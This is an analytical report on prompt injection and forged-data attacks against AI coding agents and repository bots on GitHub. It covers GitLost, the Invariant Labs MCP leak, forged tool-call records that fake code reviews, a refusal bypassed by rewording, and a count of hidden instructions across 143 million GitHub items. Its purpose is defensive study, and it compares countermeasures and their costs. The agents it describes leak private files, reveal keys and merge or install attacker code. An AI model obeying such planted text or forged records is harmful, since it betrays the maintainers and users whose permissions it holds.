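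The attacks also differed in design. Guan fitted each one to a particular product, using its prompt and, for Gemini, several comments in succession. GitInject's text attacks mostly consisted of a single request, such as one for a credential as part of a supposed audit. The paraphrase test reworded these requests but kept the same basic approach. SecurityWeek and ThreatCluster do not say which models Guan attacked, so older or weaker models may also be part of the explanation.

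Guan needed to find one attack that worked on each agent, while GitInject measured whether a given attack worked across several models and channels. Both tried to get Google's action to reveal its Gemini key through ordinary text. Guan's attempt succeeded, but GitInject's failed in all 15 runs, so the zeros in the GitInject table do not mean the channel is safe.

Guan's attacks on Claude and Gemini depended on the workflow having secrets to steal. As ThreatCluster acknowledges, the attack through a pull request's title therefore mainly threatens projects that use a riskier trigger than `pull_request`. A bot that answers issues, such as Google's, is more exposed.

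The companies' fixes were narrow. Anthropic rated the flaw critical, at 9.4 out of 10, and blocked only the program Guan had used to reveal the secrets, but Guan pointed out that another common program could read the same data. Anthropic also said that the action was "not designed to be hardened against prompt injection". Google added warnings to its prompt, which Wang and colleagues do not count as protection. GitHub first dismissed the report, then accepted the flaw as a known limitation of its design.

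All three companies paid bounties, but The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties, then kept quiet* reports that none issued a public security advisory or registered the flaw in the CVE system, the standard public catalogue of software vulnerabilities. Projects often learn from such notices that they need to update, so some may have unknowingly kept using older versions with the flaw.

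### What each countermeasure costs

Isbarov and colleagues tested several changes that maintainers can make to a review workflow against nine of their eleven attacks, leaving out the two that arrive through issues. To measure how much each change impaired legitimate reviews, they also ran five legitimate review tasks, such as finding a real vulnerability or noticing outdated documentation.

| Change to the workflow | Attacks that still worked | Legitimate tasks completed | What remained |
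|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9 of 9 | 5 of 5 | Everything |
| Do not save the workflow's token in the project folder | 6 of 9 | 5 of 5 | All four manipulated reviews, theft of the Gemini key, the billing attack |
| Restrict the agent's tools | 5 of 9 | 4 of 5 | All four manipulated reviews, the billing attack |
| Delete Markdown (.md) files before the agent starts | 3 of 9 | 4 of 5 | Both attacks in pull request text, the billing attack |
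| Review only contributions from trusted authors | 0 of 9 | 4 of 5 | None of the nine |
| Prevent the agent from merging | 9 of 9 | 4 of 5 | Everything, though the agent cannot merge |
| Cheap combination: the first three changes | 2 of 9 | 4 of 5 | The manipulated review through pull request text, the billing attack |
| Full combination: the cheap one plus trusted authors only | 0 of 9 | 3 of 5 | None of the nine |

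The starting figure of nine out of nine combines results from different reviewers, because each attack kept the workflow and model assigned to it in the earlier tests. The theft of GitHub's token through a pull request description, for example, had worked only with GPT-4o mini. A project that uses a more resistant model starts out vulnerable to fewer of the attacks.

The first change adds one line to the workflow file, `persist-credentials: false`, and did not interfere with any of the legitimate tasks. The researchers recommend it for every project, including those that don't use an AI agent. However, it removes only GitHub's token and leaves other keys in place.

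Restricting the agent's tools prevents it from running the commands that steal credentials, but one legitimate review needed a shell. The restriction cannot stop a manipulated review, because the agent can leave something out without using the restricted tools. Deleting Markdown files stops the manipulation through configuration files, but it also prevents the agent from reviewing documentation or following the project's own instructions.

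The researchers recommend the cheap combination as a baseline for projects that want automatic reviews of outside contributions. It does not stop the false audit notice in a pull request's description or the billing attack. The billing attack costs a project about $1.11 per pull request if the model complies and $0.32 if it refuses, since the provider charges for reading the text either way. A hundred such pull requests would cost between $32 and $111, which is more of a nuisance than a serious threat for most projects.

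On these figures, reviewing only trusted authors' work looks better than combining all the measures. It stops all nine attacks by itself and lets the reviewer complete one more legitimate task. The other measures may still be worth having, because filtering by author doesn't protect against a malicious configuration file that a maintainer has already merged. The filter is also more limiting than its score of four out of five suggests for projects that installed the reviewer to help with contributions from strangers, because it excludes those contributions.

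Preventing the agent from merging stopped none of the nine attacks and blocked one legitimate task. In the Codex demonstration, however, it would have kept the flawed code from entering the main branch automatically, although the agent would still have written a misleading review. How much this helps depends on whether the maintainer reads the code or simply trusts the review.

Deleting Markdown files would remove AGENTS.override.md and should also remove a GEMINI.md in a deeply nested folder. A rule that blocked only changes to AGENTS.md would miss both. But agents also take instructions from files that aren't Markdown. Isbarov and colleagues note that Gemini CLI loads custom commands from TOML files and that Anthropic's action supports custom tools written in Python and TypeScript. They did not test whether either could be used in an attack.

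Some text reaches the agent without being in a file. Li and colleagues found that Claude Code reads the five most recent commit messages and puts them in the system part of its input. Gemini CLI and Cline do something similar with file and folder names.

In one demonstration, a maintainer merged a pull request with harmless code and a commit message containing instructions that GitHub's default view hid by truncating the message. The contributor used one confused deputy, Claude Code, to give instructions to another, an agent called Aider. Claude Code followed the hidden instructions and added a comment to a source file. Aider was watching the project for comments addressed to it and took this one as an order to change Claude Code's permissions.

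Li and colleagues report that new versions of Codex, Gemini CLI and Cline include measures against the problems they found. They also want vendors to publish a list of every source their agents load, with the authority each receives. The list would help maintainers who write their own filters, though they would have to update them whenever an agent gained a new source.

Isbarov and colleagues conclude that a complete defence would exclude every agent configuration file that comes from an untrusted branch. Removing all authority from these files would defeat their purpose, because maintainers need a way to give an agent instructions it will follow. The agent program could filter the files more reliably than each project's workflow, since it already determines which files to load.

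The reviewer could load instruction files such as CLAUDE.md from the default branch instead of the contributor's, as GitHub already does with workflow files under `pull_request_target`. A legitimate change to CLAUDE.md would then take effect only after a maintainer merged it. Until then, the reviewer would see the new text as part of the proposed changes. The model would still read untrusted text, which some triage bot designs try to prevent, but the contributor's file would lose the authority that led four of the nine models to obey it after they had refused every attack in ordinary text.

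## GitHub Agentic Workflows and the leak of private repositories

A bot that can only read files and write comments can still do harm if it can read something that the person influencing it cannot. In May 2025 the security company Invariant Labs showed this with a developer's personal assistant.

According to Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025), the user had connected Claude Desktop, Anthropic's chat application, to GitHub through GitHub's MCP server. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a standard way to connect AI models to outside tools, and an MCP server is a program that provides such tools. GitHub's server works through the user's own account, according to heise online's *Attack via GitHub MCP server*. The assistant could therefore read the user's private repositories as well as the public ones.

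The user had several private repositories and a public one containing a simple Pacman game. The researchers, acting as the attacker, filed an issue in the public repository with instructions for an agent. The user then asked the assistant to look at the open issues. The model, Claude 4 Opus, read the planted issue, fetched data from the private repositories and opened a pull request in the public one. Anyone could read the pull request, which included the name of a private project, the user's plan to move to South America and the user's salary.

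Claude Desktop normally asks the user to confirm each tool call. Invariant Labs found that many users choose to allow every call and stop watching, so the assistant runs with about as little supervision as a bot on a runner.

The attack did not exploit a bug in the MCP server, which fulfilled requests from the user's assistant for the user's own files. Invariant Labs therefore concluded that GitHub could not fix the problem by patching the server. They proposed a rule, enforced by software outside the model, that an agent may use only one repository per session. Once Claude had read the public issues, the rule would have blocked its request for a private file. Invariant Labs sells a product that enforces such rules, but the rule does have an advantage over a filter for hostile text, because it works even when nobody recognizes the text as hostile. The rule also blocks harmless work, such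 as comparing two public repositories.

### The lethal trifecta

The programmer Simon Willison had worried that users would connect an agent to several MCP servers, one with private data, one with an attacker's text and one that could send data out. He observed in *GitHub MCP Exploited* that GitHub's server provided all three by itself.

Three weeks after the demonstration, Willison (2025) named the combination in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*. An agent has the lethal trifecta if it can access private data, reads content that an attacker can influence, and can communicate externally in a way that could leak the data.

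The trifecta describes data theft, which is only one kind of harm a confused deputy can do. Hardy's compiler destroyed billing records without sending them anywhere. An agent that lacks one of the three elements cannot leak private data in this way, but it may still damage whatever it has permission to change.

A triage bot that answers strangers' issues in public comments already has two of the three elements. Whether it has the third, access to private data, depends on what else it can read. If it can read only the public repository it works in, it can leak little besides any secrets on its runner.

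### How GitHub Agentic Workflows separate reading from writing

In February 2026 GitHub released GitHub Agentic Workflows, a system for running agents on GitHub Actions. Maintainers write a Markdown file that begins with settings, such as the trigger, the permissions and the choice of agent, followed by the agent's instructions in ordinary language. A command then compiles the file into a standard workflow with GitHub's protections built in.

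GitHub's *Under the hood* (2026) describes the threat model behind the design. GitHub's engineers assume that an agent will try to read and write things it shouldn't and will misuse legitimate channels. They also note that the parts of an ordinary GitHub Actions job are not isolated from each other, so an agent can find secrets in environment variables and files meant for other programs. Several of the attacks on Google's and Anthropic's actions depended on this lack of isolation.

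In the new design, the agent runs in a container, an isolated environment on the runner, and GitHub keeps credentials out of it. A separate proxy holds the key to the model provider's service and adds it to the agent's requests. A gateway does the same with the credentials for MCP servers, including the GitHub server that the agent uses to read issues and files. The agent should therefore have no keys to reveal, even if it follows an injected instruction to print them. A firewall lets the container contact only approved sites, which is meant to keep the agent from sending data to an attacker's server.

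The agent's access to GitHub is read-only by default. To post a comment, it has to submit a request to a component called safe outputs, which stores the request until the agent has finished. A separate job then checks the request and carries it out with a token that the agent never held. The Codex labeller also splits the work between two jobs, but its second job applies whatever labels the model returns. Safe outputs add several checks at this point:

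- Maintainers choose which kinds of change the agent may request, such as comments, new issues or pull requests.
- They can limit the number of changes, for instance to three pull requests per run, so that a hijacked agent cannot flood the project.
- Ordinary code removes secrets and unapproved web addresses from the text.
- An optional threat detection step looks for signs of prompt injection, leaked secrets and malicious code before anything takes effect.

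The gateway can also limit whose text the agent sees. According to GitHub's documentation, a public repository's agent by default receives only content from the repository's owners, members and collaborators. GitHub calls this integrity filtering and tells maintainers to turn it off for triage, because a triage bot needs to read everyone's issues.

GitHub says the agent reasons about a repository but "does not hold the authority to change it". This accurately describes the default design, which strongly protects against an incident like the one at Cline. But the restriction applies only to changes, and an agent can leak a private file without changing any code.

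### GitLost: a private file in a public comment

On 6 July 2026, Sasi Levi of Noma Security published an attack on a workflow of this kind. The workflow started when someone assigned an issue. Its agent read the issue's title and description and could reply with a comment. It could also read other repositories in the same organization, including private ones.

As Levi, in *GitLost*, describes it, the attack went as follows:

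1. The researchers filed an issue in a public repository. It looked like a request from a vice president of sales who had just met a customer.
2. An automation assigned the issue, which started the workflow.
3. The agent read the issue and fetched the README files of two repositories, one public and one private.
4. The workflow posted the contents of both files in a comment on the public issue, where anyone could read them.

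The Next Web's *‘GitLost’* reports that the request for the private file appeared in a list of other requests and asked what the README in the private repository said. It did not need to include code or imitate a system message. A maintainer who saw it out of context might have taken it for a colleague's question.

According to Expert Insights' *Researchers Trick Misconfigured GitHub AI Agent Into Leaking a Private Repo* (2026), GitHub Copilot refused the request when it was made on its own. Levi tried variations until one worked. The successful version began with a connecting word that made the request look like a continuation of an existing task.

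There is little evidence that this one word was the key to the attack, although several headlines and commentators treated it that way. SC Media's *'GitLost' prompt injection leaks private repos via GitHub Agentic Workflows* says only that it "seemingly" made the difference, and the press accounts do not give the number of attempts or the success rate.

GitLost is a confused deputy problem in which the agent misuses its permission to read. The person who filed the issue named a file they might have had no right to open, and the agent opened it with the organization's permission. Reading the file did no harm by itself, because its contents stayed inside the workflow until the agent's comment made them public. Both steps were within the agent's permissions, which is the danger that *Beyond Proof of Possession* warned of.

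### Why the safeguards allowed the comment

GitHub's safeguards each address a real danger, but most of them do not apply to a private README in a permitted comment.

| Safeguard | What it is meant to stop | How it applies to the leak |
|---|---|---|
| Read-only agent | Direct changes to code, issues or settings | Fetching a README is a read |
| No credentials in the agent's container | Theft of keys and tokens | The agent can use a credential through the gateway without seeing it |
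| Firewall | Sending data to an attacker's server | The data went to GitHub, which the workflow has to reach |
| Permitted kinds of output | Changes that the maintainers did not choose | The maintainers had chosen comments |
| Limit on the number of outputs | Floods of comments or pull requests | One comment was enough |
| Removal of secrets and web addresses | Leaked tokens and unwanted links | A README is usually ordinary text |
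| Threat detection, if enabled | Prompt injection, leaked secrets and malicious code | Might catch the request, but has to recognize it as an attack |
| Integrity filtering | Text from people without a role in the project | Would hide an outsider's issue, but a triage bot has to turn it off |

Keeping the credential away from the agent prevented attackers from stealing it but not from misusing it. The gateway attaches a credential to the agent's request for a file regardless of whose instructions led to the request, just as a browser attaches a user's credentials to a forged request in cross-site request forgery.

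Safe outputs failed to prevent the leak for a different reason. They restrict the kinds of changes the bot can make, but the leak was in a comment, which the bot was allowed to post because the maintainers wanted it to answer questions. A comment that quotes a private README is the same kind of output as one that quotes the public README, and about the same length, so the list of permitted outputs cannot distinguish them. To block only the comment that quotes the private README, the system would need to track where the text came from.

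Limiting the bot to a narrower kind of output would have reduced the leak, because a label carries far less information than a comment, which can hold a whole document. If a bot could only apply one label per issue from an enforced list of 24, each issue could reveal at most log₂ 24 ≈ 4.6 bits. A README of 1,000 characters takes up about 8,000 bits at one byte per character, so an attacker would need roughly 1,700 issues to extract it this way. However, with this restriction the bot could not answer users' questions.

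### What the demonstration leaves uncertain

According to Expert Insights, Noma ran the attack in its own repositories, and no organization lost any data. Cross (2026) wrote in *GitHub Prompt Injection Exposed Private Repos via Issues* in September that nobody had reported an attack on a real organization or a CVE number for the flaw.

The workflow also had more access than GitHub provides by default. According to GitHub's documentation, an agent can normally read its own repository and any public one. To let it read other private repositories, maintainers must add further authentication, such as a personal access token, which carries permissions from a user's account. A default installation in a public repository therefore lacks the access that GitLost needed. The number of organizations that have added this access is unknown.

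The researchers knew the name of their own private repository, but an outsider would also have to guess a name or first get the agent to list the private repositories. This is not strong protection, because names are often predictable, and the assistant in Invariant Labs' demonstration disclosed a private project's name in the same pull request as the rest of the data.

The account that filed the issue also matters. GitHub's documentation describes a lockdown mode that stops the agent from seeing issues, pull requests and comments written by users who cannot push code to the repository. In public repositories, lockdown mode turns on automatically when a workflow uses a custom token. If this default was in place, an outsider's issue should not have reached an agent set up like Noma's unless someone had turned lockdown mode off.

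It is unclear from the press accounts how Noma set this option or whether the test issue came from an account with no role in the repository. A test from an outsider's account would have been informative, as with the GitInject attack that worked only from the owner's account.

Levi's statement that an attacker only had to open an issue "and wait" may therefore be too broad for the default settings. It better fits projects that want a bot to answer strangers, since they have to let strangers' text through. Integrity filtering might also miss issue text that a workflow inserts directly into the prompt, because GitHub applies the filtering at the gateway.

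### A flaw in the product or in the configuration

Noma called GitLost a critical vulnerability in GitHub Agentic Workflows, and SecurityWeek's *Critical Vulnerability Exposes GitHub Agentic Workflows to Prompt Injection* adopted that description. Expert Insights instead described a "misconfigured" workflow with too many permissions and a guardrail that an attacker could bypass with the right wording.

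The case for blaming the configuration is that the attack could work only if maintainers had given the agent a token for private repositories, let it read issues from a public one and allowed it to comment there. *GitLost Flaw Lets Attackers Trick GitHub AI Agent Into Leaking Private Repos* reports a similar diagnosis from Levi himself, who attributes the danger to a mismatch between the source of an agent's permissions and the source of its input. An organization that avoided this mismatch would have been safe from the attack, even if its model obeyed every instruction.

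GitHub advertises the system as a safe way to run agents on untrusted text, and its own threat model includes an agent that misuses legitimate channels. A public comment containing private data is a clear example. The settings also make it easy to give an agent too much access. According to GitHub's *Cross-Repository Operations*, maintainers can restrict which repositories an agent's tools may read, but the setting defaults to "all" if they leave it out. A maintainer who adds a broad token so that the agent can read one private repository may therefore let it read every repository the token covers.

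The configuration explains the leak better than a defect in any single component. Copilot's refusal failed, but David C would not count that as a security boundary, and the other safeguards appear to have worked. That doesn't mean the maintainers alone are responsible. A bot can reasonably consult private code or answer public questions, but it is dangerous for the same bot to do both. GitHub's compiler already reads the settings that create this combination, so it could at least warn when a public workflow that reads strangers' issues and posts comments uses a custom token.

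Noma told GitHub about the attack before publishing it and suggested adding a note to the documentation about the risk of sharing keys between repositories. GitHub had not added the note by the time of The Next Web's July report, and it did not respond to questions from The Register.

GitHub had recognized part of the problem before GitLost. In March, it promised to add controls in the coming months based on whether a repository is public or private and on the role of the person who wrote an issue or comment. Integrity filtering, which appears in the documentation from September, provides the role-based control. The project's developers have also added a setting for data that moves from private to public repositories, but it is unclear when this took effect or whether GitLost prompted it.

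### Removing one element of the trifecta

A project that already runs such a bot can remove any of the three elements, but each option has a different drawback. Integrity filtering removes the untrusted text, but strangers then get no answer. Requiring a maintainer to approve comments before the bot posts them delays replies, but it keeps the leak from becoming public if the maintainer notices that part of a polite reply comes from a private file. GitHub supports this approval step and enforces it outside the agent's control.

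The simplest option is to limit the bot to its own public repository. Maintainers can do this by not adding a token for private repositories, or by setting the list of readable repositories to `current`. A successful injection could still make the bot post a foolish or offensive comment, but the bot would have no private files to include. The drawback is that if an organization's public software depends on private components, the bot could no longer look in those components for the cause of a bug.

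Noma also recommends sanitizing issues before the agent reads them. This is its weakest suggestion because, as Levi himself told SC Media, natural language has no clean boundary between data and instructions. In GitLost, the hostile part was a question about a README, and people ask such questions in legitimate issues every day.

An organization that needs private context could divide the work between two bots. One would read private repositories and report only to employees, and the other would answer strangers using public material. An employee could still copy a private detail into a public reply, but a stranger could no longer get a bot to do so by filing an issue. This would work only if the public bot could not read the private bot's reports, and the private bot could not both read strangers' issues and reply in public.

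## Forged data in pull requests: attacks without an instruction

*Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes attacks that need no instruction. By contrast, the attacks on Cline and on AI reviewers gave the model something to do, and in GitLost a bot treated a stranger's question as a request it should answer. Those cases fit the usual explanation that language models mistake data for instructions.

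In agent data injection, a stranger writes text that imitates data an agent normally has good reason to trust, such as the name of a comment's author or the record of a command it has run. Unlike a planted configuration file, the forged data gives the agent no instructions. The agent continues with its user's task but relies on false information.

The paper divides an agent's input into instructions *I* and data. Some of the data is trusted (*T*) because the tools or the agent program generate it, and some is untrusted (*U*) because outsiders can write it. In both kinds of attack, the attacker adds text *A* to the untrusted data:

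- Forged instruction: LLM(*I*, *T*, *U* ‖ *A*) ≈ LLM(*I* ‖ *A*, *T*, *U*)
- Forged data: LLM(*I*, *T*, *U* ‖ *A*) ≈ LLM(*I*, *T* ‖ *A*, *U*)

Here ‖ means that the attacker's text is embedded in the other text, and ≈ means that the model's output is almost the same. The model responds to a forged instruction as if its operator or user had written *A*, and to forged data as if one of its tools had reported *A*. Training a model to keep instructions apart from data does not address forged data, because the model is mistaking one kind of data for another.

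### A review that never happened

Suppose a developer asks a coding agent to look at a pull request and merge it if the code is good. The agent normally fetches the description with one tool call and the changed code with another. The attack removes the need for the second call:

1. A contributor opens a pull request containing malicious code. Its description includes an imitation of a tool call that fetches the code, followed by an imitation result that shows a harmless change.
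2. The developer asks for the review, and the agent program fetches the description.
3. The model treats the imitation as a record of a call that has already taken place, so it does not ask for the real code.
4. The model assesses the harmless change, finds nothing wrong and calls the merge command.

In the demonstration, the forged data showed a small improvement to a login page, while the real code added a script to that page. The description did not need to ask for a merge because the developer had already asked for one.

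Choi and colleagues confirmed the attack on Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI, but they report no success rate. By default, all three agents ask the user to approve commands. Claude Code's approval request named the pull request but did not show the code, and the reasoning on the screen described the fabricated review. A developer could have discovered the fraud by reading the code on GitHub, but they had given that job to the agent. A workflow that automatically merges whatever its reviewer approves, like the one in Li and colleagues' Codex demonstration, would not ask a developer for approval.

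A related attack forges the author of a comment. A developer who has run into a known error asks the agent to apply the fix that a maintainer suggested in the issue's comments. Specifying a maintainer is a sensible precaution, since anyone can comment and GitHub reports who wrote each comment. The attacker posts a comment whose text imitates the start of another comment, with a maintainer's name on it, and recommends installing a package. In the demonstration, Claude Code attributed the recommendation to the maintainer, repeated this in its approval request, and installed the attacker's package once the user approved. The attacker's comment did recommend an action, but the agents normally refused to run a command from an untrusted user, so the attack relied on the false name.

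Deceiving an agent about its tools is a slightly older idea. *An AI Agent Execution Environment to Safeguard User Data* (April 2026) included a test in which a file's contents imitated an error message, suggesting that the agent's file tool was broken. Khan's issue title for Cline's bot imitated an error message and also told the model what to install.

### Why an inexact imitation can work

Tools use delimiters, such as quotation marks, brackets, tags or line breaks, to mark where one piece of data ends and the next begins. In JSON, a common format for tool results, quotation marks separate a comment's author from its text. If a commenter types a quotation mark, the tool "escapes" it by adding a backslash before it, so that an ordinary program treats it as part of the comment. A program that reads JSON follows exact rules, so an attacker can fool it only with a character sequence that those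 rules accept as a real delimiter.

A language model has no such rules, and text that closely resembles a record can affect its output much as a real record would. Choi and colleagues tested this by giving GPT-5.2 forged JSON records that used various substitutes for the real delimiters. The forgeries succeeded in 41.8 per cent of attempts with escaped quotation marks, 43.3 per cent with curly quotation marks and 38.8 per cent with dollar signs in place of quotation marks.

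Across six models, complete forged records succeeded in 31 to 43 per cent of attempts, compared with 12 to 20 per cent for isolated fields that did not form a valid record. This suggests that the models respond more to the overall pattern of a record than to any particular character.

Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, found a similar effect inside models. They trained simple classifiers to detect how labels such as "user" and "tool" change a model's internal activity, using the same neutral passages under each label so that the classifiers could not learn from the wording. When they labelled text in the style of a user's message as tool output, the classifiers still identified it as user text with a probability of 76 to 88 per cent, so its style had outweighed its label. The experiment covered four openly available models and tested whether text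 appeared to come from a user or a tool. It did not test who appeared to have written a comment, so it supports the general explanation but does not test the pull request attack.

Models may be able to learn firmer boundaries. *LTBD* (2026) trained special markers whose effect depends on their internal representation in the model rather than their spelling. Forging the markers' spelling raised the success rate of attacks on a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, only from 0.00 to 0.48 per cent. However, the training had included the same five kinds of forgery as the test, and the markers separated instructions from data rather than a comment's author from its text.

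To forge a tool call, an attacker must also know roughly how the agent records one. Providers assemble these records on their own servers, but Choi's team extracted the format from the models with a series of prompts. Choi told The Hacker News (*New Agent Data Injection Attack Can Make AI Agents Misclick*, 2026) that a company's larger and smaller models tend to share a format, so an attacker can get it from whichever is easier to manipulate.

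### How existing defences performed

The first of the paper's two sets of measurements tested models on their own. In each of 157 cases, a model had to answer a question about a tool's result, such as who wrote the first comment, and the attack succeeded if the model returned the attacker's false value. Fifty-seven of the cases used GitHub issues or comments. All six models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, were vulnerable. On web pages, where the attacker could type the real delimiters, the attack success rate ranged from 33 per cent for Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro to 100 per cent for GPT-5.2 and GPT-5-mini.

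The second set of tests ran GPT-5.2 agents on AgentDojo's simulated email, chat, banking and travel tasks. Without added defences, 0.2 per cent of 935 existing instruction attacks succeeded, compared with 49.1 per cent of 108 new attacks that used forged data. The team then added defences one at a time.

| Defence | Forged-data attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| None beyond the model's own training | 49.1% |
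| Filter that scans incoming text for injected instructions | 50.0% |
| Second model that checks actions against the user's request | 45.4% |
| Plan fixed before the agent reads untrusted data | 40.7% |
| Random tags added to field names | 28.7% |
| Separate model to read untrusted data (CaMeL without its policies) | 25.0% |
| The same, with normal origin tracking | 23.1% |
| Rules limiting each tool call (Progent) | 22.2% |
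| CaMeL with strict origin tracking | 0.0% |

The incoming text contained no commands, and the filter caught none of the 108 attacks. The second model had little to flag because the agent was doing what the user had asked. It referred 14 attacks to a human but identified the forged data as the reason in only one. The other 13 explanations would have misdirected the human.

Random tags make the format unpredictable. If the author field has a new random suffix each time, an attacker who writes a comment in advance does not know what to imitate. In a related attack, a product review imitates a harmless button but carries the identifier of the real "Buy Now" button. OpenAI's Atlas browser resisted this attack because it uses random identifiers, which the attacker could not predict. Tags are less useful when the model has to process a whole list. It may count a forged bank transaction along with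 the real ones, even though the forgery has the wrong tag.

Removing delimiter-like characters from untrusted text also reduced the attacks, but it damaged web addresses and file paths the model needed to read. Strict origin tracking stopped every attack, but the agent completed only 36.5 per cent of ordinary tasks, compared with 86.5 per cent without it. With random tags, the agent completed 83.3 per cent.

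The gap between 0.2 and 49.1 per cent probably overstates how much more dangerous forged data is than instruction attacks. The instruction attacks came from a public benchmark, so the model's developers had more opportunity to prepare for them than for the forged-data attacks, which were new. Ye and colleagues argue that models often resist known attack patterns without reliably identifying who is speaking. They cite studies in which adaptive attackers succeeded almost every time against models with near-perfect benchmark scores. AgentDojo's results may also transfer poorly to GitHub, as they did in the live tests by Isbarov and colleagues.

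Choi told The Hacker News in July that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had confirmed that the attacks were valid, but that the team had "not been informed of any fix, whether shipped or planned". Nobody had publicly reported a real attack of this kind. In *Agent Data Injection*, a post on his laboratory's website, Choi says that the shopping attack still works on newer models, including Claude Opus 4.8. He does not say whether the pull request attack does too.

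### A clerk with a forged receipt

A shop clerk who gives refunds only for genuine purchases may refuse a customer who demands money, yet pay one who presents a convincing forged receipt. The clerk has followed the employer's rules in both cases. Teaching the clerk to resist customers' orders would not prevent the loss, but checking the sale in the shop's own records would.

The comment with a forged author closely resembles the receipt. The forged review goes further because it imitates the agent's record of its own work, as if the customer had written in the clerk's notebook that the clerk had already checked the sale. The clerk might remember that no check took place, but the model's only record of its earlier steps is the text that the agent program sends it, which includes the forged entry.

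A model that never obeyed a stranger's commands could still be a confused deputy, because it could act on a stranger's false statement about what had happened. Some developers claim to be close to building models that ignore such commands. Willison quotes Anthropic's report of a test it commissioned from Trajectory Labs, in which none of 720 injection attempts succeeded against models including Claude Fable 5 and Opus 5. That result would be reassuring about forged data only if the attempts included forged records as well as hidden commands.

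The forged review might not count as a confused deputy attack under Karp's narrow definition, which depends on who designated the resource, because the developer chose both the pull request and the action. It does fit the broader definition, because the contributor had no permission to merge the code and the agent used the developer's permission to do it. The capability remedy would not help much, because the developer's task requires a capability to merge this pull request, and the attack would succeed even if the agent could do nothing else.

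*Silent Failures in Agentic Security Evaluation* (2026) notes that teams using a provider's model cannot change what the model treats as true, only what it is permitted to do. Permission to merge should therefore depend on evidence from outside the model's input. The agent program has such evidence in its log, which records the tool calls it executed and would show that it never fetched the code. Ordinary software could refuse to merge unless the log showed a fetch of the exact version awaiting the merge. The model could still review that version badly, but a stranger could no longer get unfetched code merged by describing a fetch that never happened.

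### What a record of origin would need to cover

Each field in a tool result needs to be marked as trusted or untrusted separately. When an agent reads a comment, the author's name comes from GitHub's records and the text comes from the commenter. Marking the whole result as trusted would let a forged name in the text through, while marking it as untrusted would discard the genuine name from GitHub.

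An agent cannot tell from a field's name who chose its contents. GitHub's software supplies an issue's title, but a stranger can write it. *SPILLWAY* (2026) lets an agent act on a new target, such as a recipient, if a trusted tool returned it in a field for identities, but not if it appeared only in free text. *SPILLWAY* does not cover a provider that puts false values in those identity fields.

The model must also be unable to edit the record, or an injection could change it. In *Agentic AI Defense* (2026), separate software keeps a ledger of where each value came from, and agents receive only references to its entries and cannot create or sign them. Messages between agents pass through the same software, so a stranger's text does not become trusted when one agent repeats it to another. Labels can also be lost within a single system. CaMeL's normal mode lost track of a value's origin when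 a model extracted the value from a tool's result, which let some attacks through. Choi's team reported this to CaMeL's developers as a bug.

Some agents save information for later tasks, so the record of where it came from has to last as long as the information does. TechRadar's *Experts find AI agents can be tricked into 'remembering' fake facts* (2026) describes how hidden text on a web page can become a stored "fact" that an agent relies on weeks later. *Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents* (2026) tested labels on such memories. When 10 per cent of the items had no record of origin, the system blocked every attack but also refused about 11 per cent of legitimate actions. When 10 per cent of the confirmation labels were forged, about 9 per cent of attacks succeeded.

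*NetInjectBench* (2026), which tests agents that manage computer networks, warns that a check based on trusted records can make the wrong decision if those records are stale. On GitHub, a contributor might add another commit after a genuine review. A record that said only "reviewed" would then cover code that nobody had read, so the record must identify the version reviewed.

Even an accurate record of origin shows only who made a statement. In one GitInject test, the planted code included a comment falsely stating that the code compared secret values safely. A correct label would show that the contributor wrote the comment, but the reviewer would still have to read the code to find out that the comment was false.

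## A count of hidden instructions in 143 million GitHub items

Researchers staged most of the known attacks on repository bots, often in copies of the target project. Their tests show that such attacks can work, but not how often anyone tries them. In November 2026, Nakibly and Babo, of the security company Radware and the Technion in Israel, published a count of real attempts. They searched about 143 million issues, pull requests and comments for text that addresses an AI agent and that GitHub hides from human readers. They found 43 attacks, about one per 3.3 million items.

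### How the search worked

People write GitHub issues in Markdown, a formatting language, and the site converts the text into a web page. The page omits HTML comments, but most agents receive the raw Markdown, so a maintainer's bot can read text in a bug report that the maintainer doesn't see on the page.

The largest part of the data is a crawl of all 95.1 million public issues and pull requests created between June and September 2026. The rest comes from GH Archive, a public record of GitHub activity, which extends the data back to August 2025 and adds comments and reviews. The archive has large gaps. In August 2026 it held only about 2 per cent as many issues as the crawl.

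Nakibly and Babo searched a month of GitHub text for 3,721 typical attack phrases and got 123 candidates, of which 116 were false alarms. Some of the false alarms were ordinary English, and others were security reports that quoted an attack or tests of software that detects injections. A Google scan of web pages, published in April 2026, also returned mostly harmless matches, many of them from articles about prompt injection.

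The researchers therefore searched for concealment instead of wording, and narrowed the results in stages.

| Stage | Items left |
|---|---|
| Issues, pull requests and comments collected | 142,716,078 |
| Items with hidden text, after removal of known bots' markers | 4,902,477 |
| Flagged by a fast model, with instructions to flag doubtful cases | 34,448 |
| Kept by a stronger model | 13,141 |
| Left after removal of template text | 5,251 |
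| Confirmed by hand as addressing an AI | 2,281 |
| Attacks | 43 |

The template stage deals with forms that many projects give contributors to fill in, with guidance in HTML comments. GitHub copies the form into each new issue or pull request, so the guidance looks as if the contributor had hidden it there. Of the items the stronger model kept, 60 per cent contained only this template text.

This check treated a hidden comment as template text if a template comment made up at least half of it. An attacker could therefore have escaped the count by adding a short instruction to a copied template comment, although there is no evidence that anyone did.

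Manual review changed the result most. The stronger model had labelled 1,019 of the 5,251 remaining items as attacks, but reviewers confirmed only 32 of them. Another 830 were not findings, and 101 were projects' messages to their own agents, which can sound as commanding as an attack. Reviewers also found 11 real attacks that the model had put in a milder category, bringing the total to 43. Without the review, the study would have reported about 24 times as many attacks.

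Nakibly and Babo define an attack as text that tries to make someone else's agent act against that party's interests. A sentence that a maintainer writes to configure an agent could therefore be an attack if a stranger wrote it. They excluded harmless probes that were identified as tests in their own text. They counted text that asked an agent to run commands even if it was presented as a test, because any attacker can make that claim. A second reviewer independently labelled 243 of the items, including all 43 attacks, but the paper does not report how often the two reviewers disagreed.

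The 2,281 texts amount to 16 per million items. Nakibly and Babo compare this with about 13 per million on the open web, a rate they derive from *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang, 2026). That figure is somewhat high because it includes about 3,300 injections that Khodayari and colleagues found through separate, targeted searches. Without them, the rate is about 10 per million. The two studies also searched differently, one by phrases and the other by concealment, so the rates are only roughly comparable.

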